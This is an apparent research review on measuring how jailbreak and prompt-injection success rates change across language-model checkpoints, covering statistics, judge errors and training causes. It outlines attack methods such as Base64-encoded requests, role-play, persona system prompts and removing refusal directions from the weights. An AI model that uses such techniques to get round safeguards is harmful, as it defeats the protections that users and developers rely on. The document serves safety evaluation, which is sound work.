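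The bias affects older models as well. Attacks replayed from the other generations worked on Gemma 3 only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time, about as often as on Gemma 1. With fresh attacks, Gemma 3 had the highest ASR of the four generations, at 33.7%, compared with 21.3% for Gemma 1. Mitra ran only three seeds per model and treats the ranking as directional, but the gap between fresh and replayed attacks is large for all four.

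Chang and colleagues' results suggest that checkpoints from one run probably share more weaknesses than Gemma generations do, though new safety training could still change those weaknesses.

CAISI found an even larger gap with prompt injections. Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than the previous version, and the strongest one succeeded against it 11% of the time. After CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed attacks specifically for the upgraded model, the best one succeeded 81% of the time on held-out tasks. The 11% figure was therefore a poor estimate of how often a determined attacker could succeed. The upgrade may still have helped, since a similar effort might have broken the older version even more often.

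### Why each checkpoint needs fixed and fresh attacks

Fixed attacks are still useful because they test every checkpoint with the same prompts. If a jailbreak that failed on one checkpoint works reliably on the next, the developer knows that the training in between removed a protection. But the attacks should come from outside the training run. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) exclude any model that helped create or tune their attacks, because the test would be unfair to it. They discovered after running the tests that one included model should have been excluded, but kept it. A developer can't exclude its own checkpoints, but it can develop the fixed attacks on other models.

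Robust models are the best source of attacks for testing other models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* analyses the contest that Dziemian and colleagues reported, and finds that attacks discovered on more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the reverse. Prompts that broke a less robust early checkpoint are therefore a poor test of a more robust later one.

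A model can also score well on a fixed set by recognising the style of a jailbreak. Three of the five larger models that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts than to the same requests sent plainly. One possible explanation they give is that the models refused prompts that looked like jailbreaks, whatever the prompts asked for. A new attack that looks different could still succeed.

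Testing with new attacks made for each model can change which model a developer should choose. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two kinds of defensive training, BCT and ACT, on a smaller GPT-OSS model. BCT did better against fixed prompt injections, but ACT did better against an attacker trained separately on each defended model. That attacker succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, though the original tests of most had found success rates near zero.

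*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) limited its adaptive attacks to 40 cases per model because running them on every case would have taken too many resources. With so few cases, a difference of several points between two checkpoints could easily be due to chance.

The two tests together can distinguish a patch from a broader improvement. If ASR falls on the fixed set but not under fresh attacks, the developer has probably blocked known jailbreaks without making the model harder to break. If both fall, the improvement is more likely to be general. This works only if the attacker stays the same, because a better attacker would make the later checkpoint look weaker. If the attacker has changed, a developer that saved its earlier checkpoints can run the new attacker on them as well.

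## Could the pattern come from how it is measured?

Even if a developer runs the same attacks on every checkpoint, ASR can fall and rise again without any change in robustness. Suppose five checkpoints are equally robust and noise alone determines how their scores rank. ASR moves in a single direction in only two of the 120 possible orders, so it changes direction at least once in 98% of them. With three equally robust checkpoints, the middle one has the lowest ASR a third of the time, so noise is one possible explanation for the Nova 2 chart.

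A bend is therefore almost no evidence of a real change until the tester compares its size with the error in each measurement.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

The standard error of a measurement is roughly its typical distance from the true value. If a tester sends *n* independent prompts and a share *p* of them succeed, the standard error of the ASR is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For an ASR of 20% on 200 prompts, that is 2.8 percentage points. If two such checkpoints are tested on separate prompts, the difference between their ASRs has a standard error of √(2.8² + 2.8²), or 4 points. A 95% interval extends about twice that far each way, so the measured ASRs of two equally robust checkpoints can differ by 7 or 8 points by chance.

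A test also needs power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing an ASR of 20% from one of 15% with 80% power, at the usual 5% false-positive rate, takes about 905 prompts per checkpoint. With 200 prompts per checkpoint, the power is about 26%, so roughly three out of four such tests would miss the difference. Distinguishing 20% from 18% takes about 6,000. The Nova 2 gap was slight, so detecting it would probably have taken thousands of prompts.

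Choosing the checkpoint with the best score also introduces bias. If five checkpoints all have a true ASR of 20% and each is tested on its own 200 prompts, the lowest score will average about 16.7%. The checkpoint with that score will tend to return to 20% on new prompts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes the same effect on a 36-question capability test. The peak scores fell by 7 to 11 points on 500 questions, and the gaps between neighbouring checkpoints were smaller than the noise. The version that had looked best still scored highest, but by a much smaller margin.

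Comparing more checkpoints also raises the chance of a false alarm. Five checkpoints make ten pairs, and ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. The real figure is somewhat lower because the pairs share checkpoints. The Python library *evalci* (2026) offers Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of ten *p*-values with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead fits one statistical model to all the results. A developer can avoid most of the problem by choosing two or three checkpoints to compare before running the test.

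### Same prompts, repeated answers

Sending the same prompts to both checkpoints usually reduces the error a lot, because some prompts are simply better jailbreaks than others. With separate sets, one checkpoint may happen to get more of the good ones. With a shared set, only the prompts that work on one checkpoint and fail on the other affect the comparison. If a share *b* works only on the first checkpoint and a share *c* only on the second, then:

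standard error of the difference = √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/*n*)

Suppose 10% of prompts work on both checkpoints, 10% only on the first and 5% only on the second. The ASRs are 20% and 15%, as before, but a paired analysis needs about 465 prompts to detect the difference instead of 905. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this analysis wherever it is practical. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on capability benchmarks and found that the variance of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score, which is about half what separate questions would give, much as in this example.

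When every checkpoint is tested on the same prompts, the training curve can look smooth and still have a different shape on another, equally good set. Wang compares two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. One run scored higher at every step, but a paired analysis put the difference at only 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging the results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5 by removing much of the randomness in individual answers. Averaging would also work for ASR, although it would blur a real dip that lasted for only one checkpoint.

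The jitter between neighbouring checkpoints can be used to estimate part of the noise with little compute. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found a correlation of 0.9 or more between this jitter and the variation caused by a new seed or data order. Ettinger and colleagues used the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model, OLMo 2 13B, to estimate noise and dropped some benchmarks that were too noisy to guide development. Both worked with capability scores. For ASR, the jitter would still leave out the error that comes from the choice of prompts.

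Repeating each request reduces the standard error less than adding new requests does. For example, if a test has 50 requests, and the attack can never break half of them but breaks the other half 40% of the time, the average success rate is 20%. Trying each request once gives a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, and trying each four times gives 3.7. Treating those 200 attempts as independent would give 2.8, which is too low. Even unlimited tries would only reduce the error to 2.8, because the 50 requests are themselves a sample.

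Prompts that share a template have the same problem. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, used 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made by applying 33 strategies to 313 requests. A strategy that fails on one request will probably fail on many others, so for estimating robustness to jailbreaks in general, the effective sample size is arguably closer to 33.

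Miller advises against setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero unless the model will actually run that way, since this changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the variation between questions. It doesn't remove all the randomness either. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 plain harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five seeds. Between 18% and 28% of requests, depending on the model, got more than one label (refuse, partly comply or comply) across the 20 runs. At temperature zero, the label still changed for 5% to 12% of requests across the five seeds. Larsen attributes this partly to tiny rounding differences in the graphics processors and partly to the judge.

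Many of these flips cancel out over hundreds of requests, so they affect an overall rate less than one might expect from the figures. They matter more when a developer examines individual prompts and concludes that the latest training "broke" the model's refusal of one.

### Gemma's four generations

Mitra's study of Google's Gemma models is a good test of whether the pattern comes from how it is measured. A revision in November 2026 changed the definition of success and withdrew the claims of statistical significance, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. The study compares released generations rather than checkpoints, though the statistics work the same way.

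The attack algorithm keeps the best attack it finds for each of 288 combinations of strategy, encoding and type of harm. ASR here is the share of these stored attacks that work, so it isn't comparable with the share of all attempts that work. Mitra ran the search with three seeds per model. The table gives percentages, with the standard deviation over the seeds in brackets. The last column comes from 400 HarmBench prompts that the algorithm had not evolved.

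| Model | ASR | Answers that were not refusals | ASR without evolved attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7B) | 21.3 (3.7) | 59.4 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 19.0 (10.6) | 45.5 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 33.7 (1.3) | 68.7 | 11.3 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 12.3 (4.2) | 33.9 | 4.6 |

The first version of the paper used the middle column as its ASR. The revision counts an answer as a success only if the judge also finds it harmful, which cuts the rates by half or more. For copyright requests, the original ASR was 100% in every generation, and the revised figures are between 16% and 34%.

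The first version also reported *p*-values of about 0.03, which three seeds per model can't produce. The study used a permutation test, which measures how often a random relabelling of the results would separate the two models at least as much as the real labels do. Three seeds per model give six results, which can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. Every Gemma 3 result was higher than every Gemma 2 result, so no relabelling separates the models more than the real labels do, but swapping the labels separates them equally. The smallest possible *p*-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. The original code gave lower values because a rounding problem made it miss some equally extreme relabellings.

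The smallest possible p-value would be 2/70, or 0.029, with four seeds per model and 2/252, or 0.008, with five. The second value is just low enough to remain significant after correcting for comparisons between all six pairs of models. Mitra recommends at least five seeds per model.

A *p*-value of 0.10 slightly understates the evidence, because it compares only two models at a time. Gemma 3 has the three highest results of all 12. If the models were equally robust, the chance that any one of them would take the top three places is 4 in 220, or about 2%. This pattern was chosen after seeing the data, so it is somewhat weaker evidence than the 2% suggests. Gemma 3 also leads Gemma 2 by 6.1 points on the unevolved prompts, about three standard errors even without pairing, though this is better evidence about plain requests than about jailbreaks.

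The judge is a more serious weakness. It was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Mitra had a 70-billion-parameter version check 52 answers that the smaller judge had scored highly. The larger judge confirmed 34 (74%) of the 46 answers that the smaller one had labeled harmful. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.15 for the harmful label. The larger judge confirmed 18 of 21 answers about cybercrime but only 5 of 10 about copyright. Adjusting each type of harm by its confirmation rate lowers all four ASRs but doesn't change their order. However, these rates come from very few answers, and the check could hardly detect harmful answers that the smaller judge had missed.

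Gemma 3 was probably easier to jailbreak than the other three under this attack. The small fall from Gemma 1 to Gemma 2 could easily be noise (*p* = 0.80), so the data support one weak generation rather than a steady cycle of falls and rises. The seeds also vary only the attack search. Google trained each model once, and judging by Chang and colleagues' 150 models, another training run might have produced different weaknesses.

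### When the judge bends the curve

A judge makes two kinds of error. If it correctly flags a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the failures, a true ASR of *a* will appear on average as:

measured ASR = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

If *t* and *f* stay the same for every checkpoint, the judge shrinks the differences in ASR between them but can't reverse them unless it is worse than guessing. An inaccurate judge can flatten the curve almost completely. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checked two judges against human labels for 100 answers. Both missed 13.2% of the successful attacks. GPT-4 counted 4.8% of the failed attacks as successes, while a rule that looks for refusal phrases counted 53.2%. With these error rates, if the true ASR fell from 20% to 10%, the measured ASR would fall from 21% to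 13% with GPT-4 but only from 60% to 57% with the phrase rule.

The measured curve changes shape when the judge's error rates change between checkpoints. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time on two systems and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge counts 76% of real successes (*t*) and 16% of failures (*f*) as successes on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second. Neither equal accuracy nor using the same judge throughout is therefore enough to make the measured rates comparable. Rescoring old answers after a judge update, as Amazon could have done for Nova 2, at least removes one source of change.

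Training could shift the judges' error rates because it changes how a model writes. Chouldechova and colleagues cite one earlier result in which the measured attack success rate fell as answers got longer, possibly because of judge errors. In another result they cite, two judges often mistook one Claude model's distinctive safe answers for harmful ones. A checkpoint that has just learned to write longer answers might therefore look more robust than it is, while one that has just learned to decline by offering a safe alternative might look less robust.

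*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked safety judges against human labels, which it collected for 6,642 answers from four open models. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, several judges did little better than guessing. One was right about 45% of Llama 3.1's answers to plain requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. The title overstates the problem, because another judge had already flagged every answer in the study as harmful, so the set contained almost none of the obvious refusals that judges get right. The results describe hard cases, but those cases still decide whether one checkpoint scores a few points above another.

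Trying each request many times makes false alarms much more common. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that mistakes 1% of failed attacks for successes will count about 40% of requests as broken after 50 tries each, even if no attack works. Consistent with this, in one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that looked strongest relied on huge numbers of random variations, and it became the weakest once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

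Judges sometimes disagree because they count different things as success. Nguyen and colleagues' attack based on rarely used languages ranked first of eight attacks under a refusal-phrase rule, with a 96.0% success rate, and last under a language-model judge, with 2.7%. When they read the 50 Vicuna answers selected for scoring, they found that 31 just translated the request back into English, so the model had neither refused nor helped. If later training improved a model's translation, the two judges could easily disagree about whether its robustness had changed.

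The same researchers sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2. With one answer per request, no judge found a success. With 100 answers per request, the phrase rule counted all 50 requests as successes, the language model counted half, and one researcher's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. So Llama 2 does occasionally comply with harmful requests, but the phrase rule counted more than twice as many successes as the researcher did.

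### An ordinary system prompt

Park and colleagues tested seven open models on 50 harmful requests at temperature zero, keeping the attack prompts fixed and changing only the system prompt. The new system prompts were personality descriptions with no obvious connection to safety. Under an attack that uses the model's token probabilities, a description of a conscientious person raised ASR on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 2% to 58%. Under a different attack, a description of an agreeable person lowered ASR on Llama 3.1 from 54% to 2%.

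They also tried 15 role prompts shared online, such as "English Tutor". All 15 made the smaller Llama 2 easier to jailbreak, with ASRs from 10% to 86%. On the 13-billion-parameter version, ASR ranged from 4% to 64%, compared with 14% by default.

The paper also emphasises that at least one of the five personalities raised ASR in 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack. This is weak evidence of an effect, because chance alone would produce a similar count. If the personalities had no effect and the differences were only noise, the default would have the highest ASR of the six results one time in six, so at least one personality would beat it in about 17.5 of the 21 combinations. Many of the shifts are also only a few points, and a single request changes ASR by 2 points.

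The largest shifts are clearly real for these prompts, since a rise from 2% to 58% means 29 successes instead of one. But they may not generalise, because on two other sets of requests the smaller Llama 2 stayed at 0% with every personality under the same attack.

The system prompt is easy to overlook when comparing checkpoints. A company may revise its standard prompt between versions, and the revision could change the attack success rate (ASR) more than the training did. Even an unchanged prompt could affect ASR more at later checkpoints if the model is learning to follow system prompts more closely. Testing each checkpoint with the prompt it will be deployed with, and with two or three others, would show whether the trend in ASR depends on the prompt.

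### Two trends without a link

Suppose the measurements are perfect. Capability and ASR can still correlate almost perfectly over a training run without having much to do with each other. Here are five invented checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | 30 | 40 | 44 | 52 | 58 |
| ASR (%) | 50 | 46 | 42 | 36 | 30 |
| Change in capability | – | +10 | +4 | +8 | +6 |
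| Change in ASR | – | −4 | −4 | −6 | −6 |

The correlation between capability and ASR is about −0.99. But the two steps with a 4-point drop in ASR had capability gains of 10 and 4, and the two with a 6-point drop had gains of 8 and 6. The average gain is 7 for both pairs, so the correlation between the changes in capability and ASR is zero.

A zero correlation between changes doesn't prove that capability and robustness are unrelated. Capability might affect robustness only after a delay, or a steady cause might change both at a constant rate, which would affect the average changes but not the differences between them. Four changes are also a very small sample. With 200 separate prompts per checkpoint, each change in ASR would have a standard error of 4 points or more, so nobody could tell a drop of 4 points from a drop of 6. This noise pulls the correlation between changes towards zero even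 when a link exists.

Noise also makes consecutive changes look related. If the attack success rate measured at checkpoint 3 happens to be 5 points too high, the change from checkpoint 2 will be 5 points too high and the change to checkpoint 4 will be 5 points too low. A single error then looks like a loss of robustness followed by a recovery. Retesting checkpoint 3 on new prompts is the easiest way to check whether the loss was real.

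### The minimum a checkpoint study should report

Nguyen and colleagues list the records another researcher would need to check an ASR. For a series of checkpoints, the essential ones, with a few additions, are:

- The number of requests, tries and successes for each checkpoint, and whether the ASR counts tries or requests. Angell and colleagues take ten answers to every prompt and record both the average score and the worst case, which is a sensible default.
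- The result for every request at every checkpoint. Without these, nobody else can do a paired comparison.
- The attack, its budget and the number of times the tester repeated the whole search, along with the results for unmodified requests given the same number of tries.
- The judge's exact version and instructions, with one version scoring the saved answers from all checkpoints, and the share of non-refusals beside the share of harmful answers.
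- The judge's two error rates, measured separately for each checkpoint against human labels. Estimating a false-alarm rate of 10% to within 5 points takes about 140 answers that people have labelled harmless.
- The system prompt, temperature and maximum answer length.
- Intervals that allow for shared templates and repeated tries, and a list of every checkpoint tested, including those that didn't make it into the chart.
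- Capability scores and refusals of harmless requests for the same checkpoints, with their own intervals.

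## What could cause a real rise and fall in attack success?

If a rise in attack success rate (ASR) remains after checks on the prompts, the judge and the sampling, some change in the model must explain it. The five plausible causes are training against over-refusal, rewards that leave out safety, damage to the internal features behind refusal, new abilities that attackers can exploit, and safety training that fits known attacks too closely. Several can operate at once, but each should bring different additional changes at the same checkpoint.

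### Training against over-refusal

Boundary data teaches a model to answer harmless requests that look dangerous. Suppose the model scores each prompt for how harmful it seems and refuses anything above a threshold. If suspicious-looking harmless requests and disguised harmful ones get similar scores, the model can't start answering the harmless ones without also answering some of the harmful ones.

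For example, suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless requests and 1 for jailbreaks. With a threshold of 0.5, the model refuses 31% of the harmless requests and complies with 31% of the jailbreaks. Raising the threshold to 1 cuts harmless refusals to 16% but raises ASR to 50%. If training also makes the model better at recognising jailbreaks, so that their mean score rises to 1.5, harmless refusals stay at 16% and ASR returns to 31%.

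Some evidence supports this overlap. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) trained simple classifiers on models' activations. The classifiers separated ordinary requests from malicious ones accurately but did badly on the kind of harmless requests that models over-refuse. The paper's method for reducing over-refusal lowered the ASR of a Mistral model from 37.3% to 13.7% on one benchmark, while five other defences lowered it to between 1.6% and 6.0%. The smaller drop looks like a result of refusing less, although the methods differ in many other ways.

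*Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) found the same tradeoff in the other direction. Some models were trained on trick questions from Ruozhiba, a Chinese forum, and then on safety examples. They resisted jailbreaks better than models trained only on safety examples, but they also refused more harmless requests.

The tradeoff isn't inevitable. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tried several ways of training Google's Gemma 2 to refuse harmful requests. After ordinary SFT, it refused 36.0% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts and had an ASR of 31.0% on StrongREJECT. When the training examples also included reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful, those figures were 0.8% and 7.9%, because the model was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

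If boundary data caused a rise in ASR, refusals of harmless requests should fall at the same checkpoint. The 32B Olmo 3 Instruct model fits this well, since DPO nearly eliminated its refusals of harmless requests while its WildJailbreak ASR almost tripled. A rise in ASR with no change in these refusals would count strongly against this explanation. But a fall in them doesn't prove it, because anything that weakens refusal in general would have the same effect.

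### Rewards that ignore safety

DPO and RLVR can change how a model responds to harmful requests even if the training data contains none, because the model uses the same weights for everything. In GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, the model writes several responses to each problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose that, of eight responses to a maths problem, four are correct and earn 1 point, three are wrong and earn 0, and one declines to answer and also earns 0. Declining can never score above the average under this reward, and here the average is 0.5, so declining becomes less likely.

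That is fine for maths problems, but the model may learn more broadly that it should always answer. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, lists a reduced tendency to abstain as a side effect of RLVR. Vennemeyer and colleagues similarly suggest that during SFT, a model that sees only answered prompts may implicitly learn that every prompt deserves an answer.

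If this is the cause, adding safety data to an otherwise identical run should prevent the loss. In a similar test, Yong and Bach added 50 safety examples to a reasoning model's training and restored most of its refusals. But they trained with SFT and tested plain requests, so the result may not apply to jailbreaks during DPO or RLVR.

Combining safety data with general reasoning data doesn't seem to sacrifice much. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trained reasoning models with reinforcement learning on both kinds of problems together. Removing the general problems made the model notably worse at general tasks and no safer.

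The amount of safety data can't be the whole explanation. One of the RLVR models that Cho and colleagues tested was trained only on code, starting from an instruction-tuned Qwen model, and its rate of harmful answers to BeaverTails rose only from 14.3% to 14.9%. Olmo 3.1 became much harder to jailbreak during a long run of reinforcement learning with no separate safety data. Olmo 3 Instruct became easier to jailbreak during DPO, even though the share of safety prompts in the data was twice as large as in SFT.

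Adding safety data will probably lower ASR whatever caused the rise, so a drop after adding it doesn't show that a lack of safety data was the cause. A fairer test also gives the same data to the checkpoint from before the loss.

Suppose ASR is 30% before DPO and 50% after it. If the extra data lowers these figures to 20% and 22%, it has removed nearly all of the increase from DPO. If it lowers them to 20% and 40%, both models are safer by the same amount, but DPO still raises ASR by 20 points, which would count against this explanation.

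### Damage to the features behind refusal

Any lasting change in refusal must involve some change inside the model, so this explanation partly overlaps with the previous two. It is distinct only if training on something else, such as maths, disturbs the features that support refusal.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem compared those features in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They trained each base model to refuse with SFT, with SFT that included reasoning, and with ORPO, which adds a comparison between preferred and rejected answers. One-seventh of the StrongREJECT prompts were plain requests. All figures are percentages.

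| Model and training | WildJailbreak ASR | StrongREJECT ASR | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama, SFT with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma, SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen, SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen, SFT with reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
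| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

ORPO had the lowest WildJailbreak attack success rate in every family, and it refused fewer harmless prompts than SFT. In all three families, the refusal directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from SFT with reasoning.

The researchers also used activation patching, which copies activations from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another and measures the effect on refusal. In Llama, one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) worked against refusal under all three training methods. Its effect on the study's scale was −0.33 after SFT, −0.20 after SFT with reasoning, and −0.15 after ORPO. ASR fell in the same order, but this match alone doesn't show that the head explains the difference.

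But this is a correlation across three versions of one model, and the versions differ in other ways. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so its training set had 11,179 prompts instead of the 20,000 used for SFT. The ORPO version of Llama also scored 28.5% on 200 multiple-choice questions, compared with 35.5% for the SFT version and about 25% for guessing. ORPO's ASR may be low partly because the model has become worse at answering anything.

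The paper also links these internal differences to particular weaknesses. After SFT, Llama and Gemma were especially vulnerable to role-play and similar attacks, which the researchers attribute to the importance of attention heads in those models. They didn't test this by changing the heads and rerunning each type of attack, so this link is also a correlation.

The steering experiments are better evidence. Pushing the Gemma model trained with reasoning along its refusal direction lowered ASR by 18.8 points at the layers where that direction was largest, but by only 5.8 points at the layers that had the most effect in the patching test. Pushing the ORPO version away from refusal cut its harmless refusals from 31.2% to 20.4% with only a marginal rise in ASR. Any drop in Llama's ASR could simply reflect gibberish, because steering badly damaged the model. The SFT version's accuracy on the multiple-choice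 questions fell from 35.5% to 16.5% under a weak push and to zero under one twice as strong.

Steering shows that a feature affects refusal in a finished model, but not that training changed ASR by altering it. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* gets closer by changing the training examples themselves, in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Safety datasets often start their refusals with the same words, and the paper shows why this could make refusal fragile. If the first token of a refusal is *r*, training lowers the loss −log *p*(*r*), and the resulting push on the model's last-layer activations is:

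push = *w*ᵣ − Σ *p*(*k*) *w*ₖ

Here *w*ₖ is the vector the model uses to score token *k* as the next token, and the sum is the average of these vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. If every refusal starts with "I", training pushes the model's representation of every harmful prompt towards the same vector. Refusal can then become concentrated in a single direction, which an attacker with access to the weights can remove.

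The paper measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that matter. For the first tokens of the refusals, it equals 1 divided by the share of the most common token, so it is 1 if all refusals start with the same token and 5 if they are split evenly between five. In controlled fine-tuning, models trained on refusals with more varied openings had a higher stable rank in their activations, and removing a single direction was less effective at disabling refusal. This attack edits activations, so it is unclear whether varied openings would also help against jailbreak prompts.

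If damage to these features causes a rise in ASR, the features should change at the checkpoint where ASR rises, and restoring them to their earlier state should lower ASR without lowering maths scores.

### New abilities that attackers can exploit

A model can become easier to jailbreak without becoming more willing to help, because it understands more attacks. In a classic example from 2023, now mostly of historical interest, Wei and colleagues sent 32 harmful requests encoded in Base64 to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear answers to 91%, refused 6% and complied with 3%. GPT-4 gave no unclear answers, refused 66% and complied with 34%.

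Among the requests that got a clear answer, the two models complied at almost the same rate, about a third. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, that is one request out of three, so the match may be luck. GPT-4 was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo to the attack that only GPT-4 could understand, but more resistant to role-play attacks, which both models could understand. One well-known role-play worked on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and on 75% with GPT-4.

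In May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found that stronger models generally lose less of their capability when jailbroken. This supports the idea that complicated attacks degrade capable models' answers less, but it doesn't show that these models refuse less often.

A simple model shows how greater capability could make ASR rise and then fall:

ASR = chance of understanding the attack × chance of not refusing × chance of a competent answer

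Here are three invented checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Understands | Doesn't refuse | Answers competently | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.13 |

Refusal improves throughout, but ASR triples and then falls by more than half. Between checkpoints 1 and 2, the chance of both understanding and answering competently rises from 0.15 to 0.56, a factor of 3.7, which outweighs the small improvement in refusal. After checkpoint 2, even perfect understanding and competence would multiply ASR by only 1.8 (1/0.56), while the chance of not refusing falls to less than a third of its previous value.

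The formula works only if the tester measures refusal among attacks the model understood, and competence among attacks it understood and didn't refuse. The tester can't just use refusal rates on plain requests, because a model may refuse a request in English and comply with the same request in Base64.

Researchers can easily test whether a checkpoint understands disguised requests by giving it harmless ones in the same disguise. If it can't answer an encoded question about baking bread, its failure to answer an encoded question about explosives isn't evidence of good safety training. Wei and colleagues included a harmless control prompt for this reason, and GPT-3.5 Turbo failed the encoded versions.

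If new abilities caused the rise, ASR should go up mainly for attacks that an earlier checkpoint couldn't follow, and success on harmless versions of those attacks should go up at the same time. A similar rise for simple role-plays, which the earlier checkpoint already understood, would count against this explanation. Counting every compliant answer as a success, regardless of quality, would help test whether ASR rose only because the answers improved. If the rise then disappears, the model gives attackers more useful answers but complies no more often.

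### Fitting known attacks too closely

Safety training can also teach a model to recognise particular jailbreaks rather than harmful requests in general. In an older example from 2020, Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter studied image classifiers trained on images with small changes designed to fool them. As training went on, the classifiers' error rate on altered training images kept falling, but their error rate on altered test images fell at first and then rose. This is called robust overfitting, and stopping the training early largely avoided it.

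The analogy with language models is imperfect. The classifiers failed on new images altered by the same kind of attack, while developers of language models also have to worry about new kinds of attack. Language models also don't usually train for hundreds of passes on the same few attacked examples.

There is good evidence that safety training can be too narrow. Wei and colleagues found that every role-play attack they tried failed on Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained to refuse harmful role-play. It even refused a harmless request in the same role-play. But for every harmful request in their main set, at least one other attack worked.

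*Why Does Weak-OOD Help?* (2025) tested this more directly with a model that reads images. The researchers trained two versions of one checkpoint to refuse harmful requests written inside images, each on 500 examples of a different attack. Training on FigStep examples cut FigStep's ASR from 48% to 2%, and training on JOCR examples cut JOCR's from 60% to 4%. JOCR still succeeded 26% of the time against the version trained on FigStep, while FigStep succeeded 8% of the time against the version trained on JOCR. A third family of image attacks succeeded 30% to 32% of the time against both versions.

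More varied training seems to make models more resistant to jailbreaks. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) taught a model to draft an answer privately and then check whether it was safe. Adding three more types of jailbreak to the training data made the model more resistant to two types it had never seen. The data also grew from 63,000 to 80,000 examples, but as few as 500 examples gave strong robustness, so variety more likely explains the improvement. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that many adversarial training methods produce examples that are too alike because they aim for fixed harmful answers. Its method improved robustness by drawing out more varied harmful behaviour to train against.

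Even a huge gap in success rates between known and new attacks can occur without overfitting, because the new attack may be much stronger. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, fixed templates jailbroke a smaller GPT-OSS model 12.2% of the time, while an attacker trained against that model succeeded 94% of the time. After either of two kinds of defensive training, the trained attacker's success rate was 1%, so defences don't always fail against adaptive attacks. However, that attacker learned by reinforcement learning and may have had too few early successes to learn from.

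A tester can establish overfitting only if ASR falls on the types of attack used in training while rising on others. Ehghaghi and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen3's SafeRL version, which became harder to jailbreak by rewriting prompts but easier to jailbreak by gradient search. They compared only the start and end of its safety training, so they couldn't see whether resistance to gradient search had improved at first. If ASR rises on both familiar and unfamiliar attacks, the model is probably losing the effects of its safety training rather than overfitting to it.

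### An experiment to separate the causes

The best way to separate these explanations is to go back to the checkpoint just before ASR rises and train several branches from it. One branch repeats the original training. If ASR doesn't rise again in that branch, the original rise may have been a fluke of one run. The other branches each change one thing:

| Suspected cause | Change to the branch | Expected result if the cause is right |
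|---|---|---|
| Training against over-refusal | Replace boundary data with ordinary questions | ASR rises less, and harmless refusals stay higher |
| Rewards that ignore safety | Add a small set of safety examples | ASR rises less, by more than the same examples lower it at the starting checkpoint |
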